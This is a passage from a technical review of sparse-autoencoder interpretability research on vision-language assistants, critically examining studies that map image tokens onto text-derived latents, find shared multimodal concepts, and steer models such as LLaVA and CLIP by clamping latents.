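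The match rate is better evidence, because the new loss does not reward it directly. For DINOv2 with Gemma-2-2B, it rose more than threefold on average across the layers. It was 0.63 on images like those in the training data and 0.58 on 500 sketches, paintings, clip-art pictures and infographics. LLaMA reached similar rates. Kravets and colleagues report that editing image tokens along the dictionary's directions changed the assistant's descriptions much more reliably after this training.

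So a linear map can place much of an image encoder's information on latents that a language model learned from text. But a training loss imposes this alignment, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary assistants, whose adapters are trained without that loss.

The table gives accuracy on GQA and F1 on POPE, in percent, without the SAE loss and then with it.

| Language model | Image encoder | GQA | POPE |
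|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | CLIP | 43.0 → 41.0 | 80.2 → 75.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | DINOv2 | 43.5 → 42.1 | 72.5 → 74.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | I-JEPA | 40.5 → 39.2 | 76.4 → 69.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | CLIP | 49.6 → 44.2 | 82.5 → 77.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | DINOv2 | 47.4 → 47.3 | 83.0 → 82.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | I-JEPA | 44.9 → 42.4 | 78.5 → 79.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | CLIP | 41.3 → 44.5 | 76.5 → 79.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | DINOv2 | 41.0 → 51.6 | 78.5 → 83.3 |
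| LLaMA-3.1-8B | I-JEPA | 39.6 → 44.5 | 77.6 → 78.0 |

The scores fell in ten of the twelve comparisons for Gemma and rose in all six for LLaMA. Kravets and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity to satisfy both losses, but size is probably not the main reason, because Gemma-2-9B is slightly larger than the LLaMA model and still got worse with CLIP. A simpler pattern is that the loss helped LLaMA, whose image tokens would otherwise never have aligned, and mostly hurt the Gemma models, which would have aligned them anyway.

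That pattern suggests that alignment with text concepts helps LLaMA, but the gain might instead come from shorter image tokens. Training the adapter with a penalty on token length alone would distinguish between these explanations.

For DINOv2 with Gemma-2-2B, applying the loss to more layers raised the match rate up to a point, but applying it to all 26 reduced the match rate in the last layers. Kravets and colleagues chose the first five layers because that setting came closest to the accuracy of the assistant without the loss.

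### What a match leaves out

The test counts a match if at least one of three descriptions fits the image. In VISTA's tests on sketches and paintings, each image token activated about 0.4% of the dictionary, or nearly 70 latents if the dictionary has 16,000. An image with 256 tokens would then produce roughly 17,000 activations per layer, and the test uses only the top three. The others might represent the rest of the scene, or they might come from latents for legal phrases and computer code that happen to overlap with image tokens.

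Some matches will also occur by chance. If a randomly chosen description fits a typical image 10% of the time, at least one of three will fit $1-0.9^3=27\%$ of the time. The low match rates in early layers show that the judge doesn't accept everything, but the chance rate could still be higher in late layers, whose dictionaries may have more latents with broad descriptions such as "outdoor activities". Pairing each set of descriptions with a different image would measure the chance rate at every layer.

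The match rate also doesn't measure whether the latent is active in the right place. After VISTA training, Kravets and colleagues tested this on 380 COCO images. When one of the top three latents described an object in the picture, they checked whether the image token that activated it most lay inside the human-drawn box around the object. The table gives the share of cases in which it did.

| Image encoder | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
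|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| I-JEPA | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| DINOv2 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

With CLIP and Gemma-2-2B, the latent for "cat" was usually strongest on a token that didn't cover the cat. A likely explanation is CLIP's outlier tokens, which store information about the whole scene in patches of plain background. DINOv2 has outlier tokens too, but its training rewards information about each patch.

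Kravets and colleagues also counted how many different tokens per image supplied the strongest latents across Gemma-2-2B's layers, and found an average of about five for CLIP, eight for I-JEPA and nine for DINOv2. Venhoff and colleagues used CLIP with the same language model, so their match rate may describe only a few of the 256 image tokens. That rate is reasonable evidence that some late image tokens activate suitable text latents, but it is far from showing that image tokens in general are "fully mapped" onto them.

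### Words near the input

EmbedLens, the method of Fan and colleagues, compares image tokens with words instead of latents. A language model has one input vector, or embedding, for each entry in its vocabulary. EmbedLens computes the cosine similarity between an image token and each of these embeddings, then lists the five closest entries. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so long image tokens do not distort the comparison.

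Fan and colleagues tested whether these entries name what is in the picture, using only the COCO image tokens inside the box around a labelled object. At the input, about 2% of these tokens had the object's label among their five closest entries. The share rose quickly and levelled off at about 10% after the seventh layer. If image tokens were completely misaligned with language at the start, the share at the input should have been zero.

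Two percent is small but far above chance. LLaVA-1.5's language model has a vocabulary of 32,000 entries, so five random guesses would include the right one about 0.016% of the time. The real chance rate may be higher, because some words are close to many image tokens regardless of what the picture shows. One could measure that rate by comparing tokens with the labels of objects from other images.

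The two tests measure different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with Venhoff and colleagues' convergence at layer 18. EmbedLens can match a token to a word when only one aspect of the token resembles that word, while the reconstruction error covers the whole vector. The dog token in the earlier example would have a high error, but "dog" could still be among its closest words. The models also differ. LLaVA-1.5's training adjusted the language model and used a two-layer projector, so its image tokens had more ways to align early.

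EmbedLens probably also misses some alignment because it compares image tokens with isolated words. *LatentLens* (2026) compares them with the vectors that a language model produces for words inside short phrases. In 20 random examples from ten models, the closest phrases generally described the picture better than the words found by EmbedLens-style matching or the logit lens. For one image token at the input of a model that combines the language model OLMo with SigLIP, the closest isolated words were "hairy", "Skinny" and "flashy", while one of the closest phrases was "the cat's tail is frizzy". These are illustrations, not a measurement, but they suggest that some image tokens have a meaning in language well before the middle layers.

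Fan and colleagues agree with Venhoff and colleagues that the first layers do little for image tokens. They retrained LLaVA-1.5 so that image tokens skipped the early layers and entered the language model later:

| Layer where image tokens enter | Average score |
|---|---|
| Input | 52.7 |
| 4 | 53.2 |
| 5 | 53.3 |
| 6 | 52.9 |
| 8 | 51.9 |
| 10 | 51.3 |

Letting image tokens skip the first few layers did not reduce performance on average, and the small gains came from tasks that require locating an object. Inserting them at layer 8 or 10 made the assistant slightly worse, perhaps because fewer layers were left for information from the image to reach the words of the question. If image tokens were best inserted as deep as the convergence at layer 18 suggests, inserting them later should have helped.

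In a separate test, retraining the assistant without feed-forward updates to image tokens lowered its score on general questions about images only from 58.7 to 57.8. Removing attention between image tokens instead left that score at 58.7, but the score for locating objects fell from 54.0 to 37.2. If either kind of update is needed to turn image tokens into text concepts, most ordinary questions don't require this conversion. The retrained models might still convert the tokens in another way, and applying a text dictionary to them would show whether they do.

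### Models that learn from images and text together

Gemma 2 learned from text alone, so a frozen copy has no directions learned from images, and a text dictionary is a sensible tool for it. Newer models often learn from images during their main training, and the larger versions of Gemma 3 accept images. McDougall and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for Gemma 3 on text, so the layer-by-layer test can be repeated on such a model.

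A high error would be even harder to interpret there, because the model may have learned concepts it uses only for images. A text dictionary would lack latents for those concepts, however well the model represented them. The match rate would be more useful because it could still show whether image tokens activate the latents for words that describe the picture.

Other researchers have trained new dictionaries instead. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) trains SAEs on the image tokens of Gemma-4 E2B, at layer 26 of 35. *Line of Sight* (2025) trains a single dictionary on a mixture of image and text tokens.

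## What do dictionaries trained on an assistant's own activations find?

A text-trained dictionary can only match an image token to concepts found in text. An SAE trained on the assistant's own activations can also learn latents for things that people see but rarely write about, and latents active on both image tokens and words. Researchers first looked for units shared between images and words among the language model's neurons.

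### Multi-modal neurons in the language model

These neurons are in the language model's MLPs rather than the residual stream. Schwettmann and colleagues used gradients to find MLP neurons that help a language model turn visual information into words. In *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023) replaced the gradients with a simpler score and applied it to LLaVA and a similar assistant, InstructBLIP.

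The score measures how strongly a neuron pushes the model towards the word it is about to write. Let $o_i$ be the neuron's activation at the last position in the sequence, $\mathbf{w}_i$ the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream for each unit of activation, and $\mathbf{u}_t$ the output matrix's vector for word $t$. The neuron's score for that word is

$$s_{i,t}=o_i\,(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_t)$$

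Pan and colleagues score each neuron for every noun in the assistant's output by multiplying the neuron's activation by its dot product with the noun's vector. For example, when LLaVA is about to write "dog", a neuron with an activation of 3 and a dot product of 0.2 scores 0.6. The researchers then rank the neurons of all layers together and call the top ones multi-modal. Most of these neurons are in the later layers.

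This score doesn't depend on the image, so a neuron that promotes "dog" wherever the word fits, even in a conversation without pictures, would score just as high. The researchers therefore also drew heatmaps of the neurons' activations on image tokens. But each heatmap averages several top neurons, so it doesn't show that any single neuron is active both on the dog in the picture and just before the word "dog".

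The concentration in later layers may also come partly from the score, which counts only a neuron's direct effect on the output. If a neuron in layer 10 adds a vector that later layers convert into "dog", that indirect effect adds little to its score.

Pan and colleagues report that the neurons for a noun are stable when the image tokens are reordered and across different pictures of the same thing. Some of this stability is built into the score, which includes a dot product that is the same whenever the word is the same. Their specificity test has a similar problem. It compares a neuron's average score on related words with its average on random words, but the related words are the ones the neuron promotes most. A more informative test would have LLaVA write "dog" in answer to a text-only question. If the same neurons scored highest, they would be neurons for producing the word, whatever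 their role in vision.

### One dictionary for image and text tokens

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied the modality gap) trained an early large SAE for this kind of assistant. They used LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, and had a larger multimodal model describe the latents. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, later borrowed their idea of masking everything in an image or text except the parts that activate a latent.

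*Line of Sight* also studies LLaVA-NeXT, using a version with a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. It trains SAEs on the residual stream at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, with a mixture of image and text tokens from 1.2 million captioned images. Each SAE has about 32,000 latents and an average L0 of only 5.

To check the reconstructions, they inserted them into the model and measured loss recovered. This compares the model's usual prediction loss, $L$, with its loss when it receives the reconstructions, $L_{\text{SAE}}$, and when it receives zeros, $L_0$:

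$$\frac{L_0-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_0-L}$$

When a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.6 with the SAE's reconstructions in place of its activations, and 8.0 with zeros in their place, the SAE recovers 5.4/6.0, or 90%, of the loss added by zeroing. The SAEs' scores were fairly competitive with those of SAEs for text-only models.

A harder test used three benchmarks of questions about images, MMMU, MMMU-Pro and A-OKVQA. Accuracy fell only slightly when reconstructions replaced all the image tokens, but when they were used at every position, it fell almost to chance and the model failed to give coherent answers. The researchers suggest that the SAEs did poorly on complex multiple-choice questions because they were trained mostly on captions and simple instructions. An L0 of 5 may also be too low for text tokens that must encode a question, its answer options and the model's reasoning about them.

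The small loss on image tokens is weak evidence of good reconstruction, at least in the deeper layers. In another experiment in the same paper, setting all the image tokens to zero after layer 12 had a negligible effect on the coherence of the model's descriptions. The researchers infer that information from the image has moved to the text tokens by then, so a poor reconstruction at layer 16, 20 or 24 might do little harm. Coherent descriptions can still be inaccurate, so benchmark scores with the image tokens set to zero at each layer would be a better baseline. Without those scores, the results at layers 8 and 12 are the most informative.

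A test on ImageNet classes gives better evidence that the dictionaries contain visual concepts. For random pairs of classes, the researchers averaged the image tokens for each class, subtracted one average from the other, and looked for a short weighted sum of decoder directions that pointed the same way as the difference. Fewer than 100 latents gave a good approximation. Random vectors needed many more, and neurons also worked less well than latents. Latents with positive weights tended to be active on pictures of the first class, and those with negative weights on pictures of the second.

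The dictionaries were much less useful for adversarial noise, which consists of small image changes optimised to make the model give a wrong answer. The noise changed hundreds of latents, and the ones that changed most seemed unrelated to the wrong answer.

### The same concept in a picture and in words

Olson and colleagues looked for shared latents by presenting the same concept as a picture and as text, then comparing the active latents of a ReLU SAE on the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5. For text, they asked a question such as "What is a clock?" without an image. For images, they showed a photograph of a clock and asked for a description, without naming the object in the request. The most active 1% of latents overlapped to a large extent for nearly all the classes they examined.

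However, the image-side latents come from LLaVA's written response, not from the image tokens. A description of a clock probably contains the word "clock", so both sides of the comparison are text about clocks. The overlap shows that LLaVA recognised the object and wrote about it, as any working assistant would. Some latents may also be active on any explanatory English prose. Comparing the definition of a clock with a description of a dog would show how much overlap to expect between unrelated concepts. Olson and colleagues call the result qualitative and preliminary.

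They did examine image tokens in a second experiment, with one SAE on the projector's output and another on layer 6 of the language model. In their examples, the main active patches were the same in both places, and more patches were active at layer 6. This suggests that visual information stays at the same patch positions through the early layers, but the experiment doesn't test whether words activate the same latents.

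According to *SAE++* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Lou and colleagues use SAE-V to interpret an assistant's cross-modal latents, then use those latents to filter training data and improve alignment.

### Retraining a text dictionary

Researchers can take a text-trained dictionary and continue training it on an assistant's activations, instead of starting from random weights. Each latent keeps its number, so they can see which ones change. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026), Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues did this for LLaVA-MORE, which combines CLIP with LLaMA-3.1-8B. They started from Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for that language model, and used 50,000 questions about photographs from the VQAv2 dataset.

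They trained separate versions on text tokens, image tokens and both, plus one on both that started from random weights. The errors are the percentage of variance left unexplained on held-out data.

| Training tokens | Start | Millions of tokens | Average error | Highest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text dictionary | 3.2 | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| Image | Text dictionary | 28.4 | 3.7% | 12.3% |
| Both | Text dictionary | 31.6 | 3.2% | 12.3% |
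| Both | Random | 31.6 | 5.0% | 19.8% |

Text-only training converged quickly, with about a tenth as many tokens. Training on images alone or on images and text together took longer and ended with a higher error. These two results are hardly separate, because 90% of the tokens in the mixed data are image tokens.

The versions probably also had different tasks. If each error was measured on the kind of token that the SAE trained on, the text-only SAE had the easier task of reconstructing text with a dictionary trained on text. Its low error then doesn't measure how well it would reconstruct image tokens. The low error could also depend heavily on a few vectors. Language models often give the first token in a sequence an extremely long vector, and an SAE that reconstructs this token well can explain most of the variance in a short question.

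The last two rows are a fairer comparison, because only the starting weights differ. Starting from the text dictionary lowered the error from 5.0% to 3.2%, so what the SAE had learned from text helped somewhat with a sequence of mostly image tokens. But the SAE that started from random weights still explained 95% of the variance.

Batra and colleagues extended the method to two more assistants, PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5, and again found that text-only training gave the lowest error. The two papers share most of their authors and some of their LLaVA-MORE results, so the evidence from that model counts only once.

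### Which latents change

Both papers look for changed latents in the text-only version, because training on image tokens sharply rotates many decoder directions in the early layers. Text tokens receive information from the image through attention, so their activations can also change when the assistant learns to use images. These latents therefore describe the image information that reaches the question's text tokens, rather than what the image tokens contain.

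A latent counts as adapted if the cosine similarity between its old and new decoder directions is in the lowest 25% and its "visual energy", the average squared activation on questions about images, exceeds a small threshold. About 5% of latents met both conditions in LLaVA-MORE, 13% in InternVL3.5 and 20% in PaliGemma 2. These shares are a poor measure of how much visual training changed each model, because the similarity condition always selects a quarter of the latents, even if no decoder direction changed much.

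Naghashyar and colleagues compute visual energy only on text tokens, despite the measure's name, so a latent for question marks could score high. Batra and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't separate activation caused by the image from that caused by the text. They therefore changed the image while keeping the text fixed, and the average activation of their selected latents fell, which is better evidence that those latents depend on the image.

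The training text may also have caused some of the changes. The dictionaries were first trained on general text and then retrained on short questions about photographs, so some directions may have rotated to fit the questions rather than changes in the language model. Retraining the same dictionary on the original language model's activations for the same questions would measure this effect.

To find out what the adapted latents encode, both papers compare general questions with questions about where things are. In the second paper, a latent becomes a candidate if it is active on at least 5 percentage points more of the tokens in the spatial set and its odds ratio is at least 3. Suppose a latent is active on 8% of tokens in the spatial set and 2% in the general set. The gap is 6 points, and the odds ratio is

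$$\frac{0.08/0.92}{0.02/0.98}\approx4.3$$

so the latent qualifies.

Such a latent might respond only to the word "left". The researchers therefore replaced each question with a supposedly neutral prompt and kept only the latents that stayed active. In the second paper, about 60% of the spatial candidates passed. But the prompts include "Describe the positions of objects in the image" and "Describe how the items are arranged", which are also about space, so a latent for the general topic of position could pass this filter without using the picture. A prompt such as "What colours do you see?" would be a stricter test.

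After these steps, 711 of about a million latents remained in LLaVA-MORE and about 1,400 of 416,000 in PaliGemma 2. The remaining latents include ones for "above", "across from", "left of" and the direction something faces. The researchers labelled the facing-direction latent from its top examples in two datasets, and the label predicted with an F1 of 0.8 which other examples would activate it. In LLaVA-MORE, a small group of attention heads in the middle layers seems to supply much of the spatial information. One of these heads attends to the relevant objects in several questions about what is on top of what.

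The same procedure found 1,070 latents in PaliGemma 2 for reading text in images. In LLaVA-MORE, the text-reading latents aligned with the parts of the image that contain text. Removing individual spatial latents also lowered accuracy on the relations they seem to encode, which makes it less likely that these latents respond only to the wording of the questions.

### Groups of visual latents

Most of these dictionaries are flat lists that don't link a latent for trucks to one for jeeps. Zhao and colleagues add a second SAE that takes the first one's decoder directions as its input, and train the two together. If the directions for "truck" and "jeep" activate the same latent in the second SAE, that latent becomes their parent, perhaps representing "vehicle". Another parent in their examples covers pinwheels and waterwheels.

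Their score, Hierarchical Mono-Semanticity (HMS), adapts the MonoSemanticity score to these groups. Each first-level latent $u$ gets a vector $\mathbf{R}_u$, the average embedding of the images that activate it, weighted by activation. The score for a parent with $m$ children is the average similarity between the children's vectors:

$$\text{HMS}=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{u<v}\cos(\mathbf{R}_u,\mathbf{R}_v)$$

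They tested three assistants, but only the LLaVA-1.5-13B activations come from the language model, at layer 39. The activations for Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 come from the image encoder. The table gives the average score for LLaVA-1.5-13B on four image datasets, along with two of the eight baselines. The Matryoshka SAE was the strongest baseline on all four datasets.

| Images | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | SAE++ |
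|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| COCO | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| iNaturalist | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

A high HMS doesn't require any of the latents to be monosemantic. A parent gets a perfect 1 if its two children are equally active on every image, because their average vectors are then identical. It also gets a 1 if its children are copies of one another. On COCO, the median score for SAE++ was 0.997. Distinct concepts such as trucks and jeeps would be unlikely to have such similar averages, so some groups may consist of near-duplicates or of latents that are active on almost everything.

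HMS also uses only images, so it can't show whether the word "vehicle" activates any of the latents grouped under vehicles. Zhao and colleagues leave the language side to future work.

### Do the image and text descriptions match?

Liao and colleagues test this for each latent. They train TopK SAEs on image and text tokens at four layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with an expansion factor of 32 and $K=256$. For each latent, they collect images and captions that strongly activate it and mask the parts that don't. One model describes each masked image. A larger language model summarises the image descriptions and the text examples separately, then judges whether the two summaries describe the same concept.

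At layer 5, writing individual descriptions before summarising them produced a summary for 98.8% of latents, compared with 66.4% when a model had to summarise the masked examples directly. For one latent whose text examples all mention Big Ben, the direct method found nothing in common among the images, while the two-step method produced "tall ornate clock tower with pointed spire". The higher rate doesn't mean that the summaries are right, because a model that nearly always produces a summary may invent some.

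The researchers compare an ordinary TopK SAE with their structured SAE, which encourages each latent to stay within one region of an image. They first group patches that attend to each other and lie close together. They then penalise latents that are active in several groups. If $s_j^g$ is the square root of the number of patches in group $g$ that activate latent $j$, the penalty is the average over all latents of

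$$\Big(\sum_g s_j^g\Big)^2$$

A latent active on four patches in one group gets $2^2=4$. If two of those patches are in another group, it gets $(\sqrt2+\sqrt2)^2=8$. A second term encourages the patches within a group to use the same few latents. Neither term rewards a match between images and text.

The table shows the change from the ordinary SAE to the structured one. The first column of percentages is the share of described latents with both an image and a text summary. The second is the consistency rate, the share of those latents whose summaries match. Multiplying the two gives the last column, the share of all described latents with matching summaries.

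| Layer | Both summaries | Consistency rate | Matching, of all described latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2% → 72.1% | 29.4% → 33.7% | 22.7% → 24.3% |
| 10 | 77.0% → 48.2% | 32.7% → 36.6% | 25.2% → 17.6% |
| 15 | 68.1% → 40.4% | 32.2% → 34.8% | 21.9% → 14.1% |
| 20 | 65.6% → 54.9% | 30.8% → 31.9% | 20.2% → 17.5% |

Liao and colleagues emphasise that the consistency rate rises at every layer. But the structured SAE also has fewer latents with both kinds of summary, and the share of latents with matching summaries falls at three of the four layers. The structured SAE seems to make many mixed latents purely visual rather than give them a shared meaning.

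The same shift makes the monosemanticity results harder to interpret. The structured SAE's image score is higher at every layer among latents with both summaries (0.534 instead of 0.501 at layer 10, for example), but lower at three of the four layers among purely visual latents. Averaged over both groups, the score at layer 10 falls slightly, from 0.498 to 0.489, so the improvement among latents with both summaries at that layer may come from lower-scoring latents moving into the purely visual group. The structured SAE does better overall only at layer 5.

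Most of the ordinary SAE's latents have both an image summary and a text summary, but only about three in ten of those have summaries that match. A latent being active on both images and text is therefore weak evidence that it represents a shared concept. One of the structured SAE's latents is active on pictures of pugs and on the word "umpire". Another is active on pictures of city skylines with writing and on captions about Pomeranians. Others do match, such as a latent for dogs with their tongues out.

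Even the rate of three in ten is hard to interpret without a baseline. Any consistency score above zero from the language model counts as a match, so loose connections may count too. Pairing each latent's image summary with another latent's text summary would show how often that happens. An untrained SAE would be another useful baseline.

### Neurons and latents on the same test

*Line of Sight* compares one assistant's neurons and latents on the same cross-modal test. For each neuron or latent, expert raters saw examples from across its range of activations, with images and text shown separately. They described what the unit responded to in each, or marked it as uninterpretable, then judged whether the two descriptions matched. A unit with matching descriptions counts as multimodal.

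The latents were only slightly more interpretable than the neurons, and both were highly interpretable at every layer. The share of multimodal units rose with depth for both. The clearest difference was that a far larger share of neurons than latents had a meaning only in text. *Line of Sight* concludes that neurons compare favourably with latents for image information, unlike in text-only language models.

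This is weak evidence that an SAE is necessary for finding shared concepts in an assistant. Unlike the MonoSemanticity score, the test doesn't automatically penalise neurons for being active on every input. But the sample was small. The paper reports 25 latents and 50 neurons from five layers and gives a total of 250 units, but the total would be 375 if those counts were per layer. With 25 latents per layer, an observed share of 40% would be compatible with a true share from about 23% to 59%. The paper also doesn't specify whether its neurons are MLP units or coordinates of the residual stream, and we have a clear reason to expect them to line up with concepts only if they are MLP units.

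Liao and colleagues did not find this rise with depth; their ordinary SAE had slightly fewer matching latents at layer 20 than at layer 5. The two studies used different models, judges and L0 values (5 in one and 256 in the other), so it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement. Rating the neurons of Qwen2.5-VL with the same automated method would help, because a trend in the neurons can't come from SAE training.

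The larger number of text-only neurons may be because Vicuna's neurons formed mostly during training on text, before the model had received any images. The SAE learned from a mixture of image and text tokens, so its training favored using many latents for images from the start.

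## Does changing a latent change what the model says?

Top-activating images only show a correlation. A latent whose top images all contain pencils might respond to pencils, desks or thin parallel lines, and later layers might not use it. Researchers can test whether a latent affects the output by steering, which means setting its activation by hand. If the model starts mentioning pencils, the latent's decoder direction must affect the output.

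A latent's top images depend on the SAE's encoder, while the effect of steering it depends on the decoder. If both suggest that the latent represents pencils, that label is much better supported than it would be by either alone.

Even then, the model may not use the latent's direction. Suppose later layers recognise pencils by measuring a vector along a direction $\mathbf{p}$ and ignore a perpendicular direction $\mathbf{q}$. If a latent has the decoder direction $0.6\,\mathbf{p}+0.8\,\mathbf{q}$, setting it to 10 adds 6 units of $\mathbf{p}$, and the model writes about pencils, even though photographs of pencils might only ever produce $\mathbf{p}$. Removing the latent has the same problem. If its encoder and decoder directions are equal, a photograph with 10 units of $\mathbf{p}$ activates it at 6, and setting it to zero removes 3.6 units of $\mathbf{p}$. This may happen in practice, since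 the soft-frozen SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues, whose decoder directions stayed close to random ones, edited a language model about as well as trained SAEs.

### Clamping a latent in LLaVA's image encoder

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* steers LLaVA-1.5-7b through its image encoder and leaves the language model unchanged. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 latents on patch tokens from layer 22 of CLIP, taking two random tokens from each ImageNet image. They then inserted it between CLIP and LLaVA's projector. To steer, they clamp one latent, which means fixing its activation at a value $\alpha$ on every patch token. If $\hat{\mathbf{v}}_i$ is the SAE's reconstruction of token $i$, $a_i$ the latent's original activation there and $\mathbf{d}$ its decoder direction, LLaVA receives

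$$\hat{\mathbf{v}}_i+(\alpha-a_i)\,\mathbf{d}$$

In one example, LLaVA received a plain white image and the instruction "Write me a short love poem". Raising a latent for pencils made the poem begin to describe attributes of pencils, and at high values the poem was only about pencils. Raising latents for polka dots, shipwrecks and rainbows had similar effects on titles LLaVA wrote for scientific articles.

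To measure the effect, they asked LLaVA to name what the image showed in exactly one word, with and without a latent clamped at 100. They then computed the CLIP similarity between each answer and the 16 images that most activate the latent. They ran this test on the white image with 1,000 latents, and on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ten latents.

| | White image | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
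| Similarity without steering | 0.212 | 0.211 |
| Similarity with steering | 0.259 | 0.263 |
| Gain relative to the unsteered score | 22% | 25% |
| Gain as a share of the reference range | 48% | 53% |

The reference range runs from 0.185, the average similarity between an ImageNet image and a random class name, to 0.283, the average with the correct name. Steering raises the score by about half of this range. Pach and colleagues describe the improvement as about 22% "when considering the range", but 22% is the gain relative to the unsteered score.

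Neither percentage measures how many latents worked. On the white image, the average would be the same if every latent had a moderate effect, or if two-thirds reached 0.283 and the rest did nothing. The choice of latents may also have improved the results. The 1,000 tested were the first in the dictionary, so they all belong to the smallest Matryoshka group if the paper used its usual proportions. The 4,096 latents in that group have to reconstruct the vectors without the other 61,440, so they probably have larger effects than most of those.

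Pach and colleagues report no comparison with CLIP's neurons and none of the following three controls. Steering with a random direction of equal length would be a useful control, although it would be unlikely to move the answer towards one particular latent's images. One could also compare each steered word with the images of a different latent, which needs no new answers from LLaVA. If steering also raised that similarity, part of the gain would come from replacing a word like "white" with the name of any object. To test whether the SAE is necessary, one could steer with the average patch token from the 16 top images minus the average over all images.

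### Side effects and reconstruction loss

The poem about pencils also shows a side effect, because at high values LLaVA stopped following the instruction to write about love. One-word answers can't show this kind of damage. A better test would be to ask the model about other objects in the same photograph while the latent is clamped, and report how much worse the answers get as $\alpha$ rises.

Clamping is also unnatural because it gives the latent the same activation on all 576 of LLaVA's image patches, while a real pencil might cover only 20. Strong steering therefore shows what the direction can do, but not its effect at normal strength on the patches where it normally occurs.

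Pach and colleagues also removed concepts by setting latents to negative values. As they lowered the knife latent for a photograph of a cutting board with knives and strawberries, LLaVA first mentioned wooden utensils instead of knives, then mentioned neither, but still described the board and the strawberries. In another photograph, the same method made LLaVA call a laptop a computer monitor and then leave it out, while still mentioning a pencil holder. These results suggest that the effects are fairly specific, but they cover only two photographs. A latent set to zero contributes nothing, so a negative value goes beyond removing the concept and pushes the vector in the opposite direction.

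Inserting the SAE can change the answer even if nobody touches a latent, because LLaVA receives the reconstruction instead of CLIP's own vectors. An SAE of the same type and width for the CLS token at this layer explains 76.6% of the variance, and the paper gives no figure for the patch-token SAE. Running LLaVA with the SAE in place but nothing clamped would separate the effect of the reconstruction from that of the latent. Alternatively, one can add the change to the original vector:

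$$\mathbf{v}_i+(\alpha-a_i)\,\mathbf{d}$$

This keeps whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

### How many CLIP latents can be steered?

*Steering CLIP’s vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* measures steering across thousands of latents. Joseph and colleagues compared each image's CLIP embedding with 5,000 words and converted the similarities into probabilities. They then set one latent to a high value and computed the probabilities again. With $P$ for a word's probability before steering and $\tilde P$ for its probability afterwards, the steerability score is

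$$S=\text{average over images of}\;\sum_{\text{words}}(\tilde P-P)^2$$

If steering moves all the probability to one word that had almost none before, the score is close to 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over $n$ such words, the score is about $1/n$. In the paper, a latent counts as steerable if its score exceeds 0.10, so a latent that promotes nine words equally would qualify.

Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that a latent that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally would score as high as one that promotes two related words. Conversely, one of their latents promotes "sand", "desert" and "beach" but no single word consistently, perhaps because the vocabulary lacks the right one.

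In the deeper layers, 10–15% of latents were typically steerable. At layer 11, the last layer of CLIP ViT-B/32, 1,322 of 12,000 latents were steerable with their activations set to 150, including about 100 that moved nearly all the probability to one word, such as "dragon". The proportion of steerable neurons was similar. The advantage of latents is that there are more of them. A quarter of the latents (12,000) gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words, while a quarter of the neurons (192) gave access to about 50. That is one word for every 22 latents tested, compared with one for every four neurons.

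The layer 11 result is weak evidence about how CLIP processes images, because only a rescaling and the final projection come after that layer. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the CLS token and $s$ is large, $\mathbf{x}+s\mathbf{d}$ points almost the same way as $\mathbf{d}$, whatever the image shows. The score therefore depends mainly on which words lie closest to the decoder direction, and any direction, even a random one, has some closest words. With CLIP's temperature of 1/100, even small differences in similarity can concentrate the probability on a few words. Neurons in the residual stream are fairly arbitrary directions, so their similar success rate suggests that many random directions would also count as steerable. Testing 12,000 random directions would show whether they do.

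### Removing misleading correlations

Removing latents to improve a classifier is a harder test, because the change has to be useful. Joseph and colleagues used two datasets in which an irrelevant property can mislead CLIP. In CelebA, the task is to classify celebrities as male or female, and the irrelevant property is hair colour. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell water birds from land birds, and the irrelevant property is the background, because researchers pasted the birds onto pictures of water or land.

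They selected latents that are more active when the misleading property is present and set them to zero, much as they did with latents for written words. In the strict condition, they chose the selection threshold that did best on both overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst group, the combination of class and misleading property that CLIP gets wrong most often. In the relaxed condition, they prioritized the worst group and allowed accuracy on other groups to fall by up to 4%. The table gives the highest worst-group accuracy across all layers, in percent.

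| Units set to zero | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 22.4 |
| Selected latents, strict | 81.1 | 24.6 |
| Selected latents, relaxed | 86.7 | 36.6 |
| Selected neurons, relaxed | 80.6 | 22.4 |
| Random latents, relaxed | 78.9 | 22.6 |

This is the best evidence in the paper that latents can do something neurons can't. Overall accuracy rose slightly in both of the best relaxed results, so the gains did not come from lowering accuracy on the other groups as a whole. Joseph and colleagues tried several SAEs per layer and only one set of neurons, but the extra attempts don't explain the advantage, because both results came from plain ReLU SAEs.

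The strict gains are small. CelebA scores change in steps of about 0.56 points, which is consistent with a worst group of 180 pictures, so the gain from 77.8% to 81.1% is about six more pictures classified correctly. On Waterbirds, even 36.6% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so CLIP still mostly classifies pictures in that group by their background.

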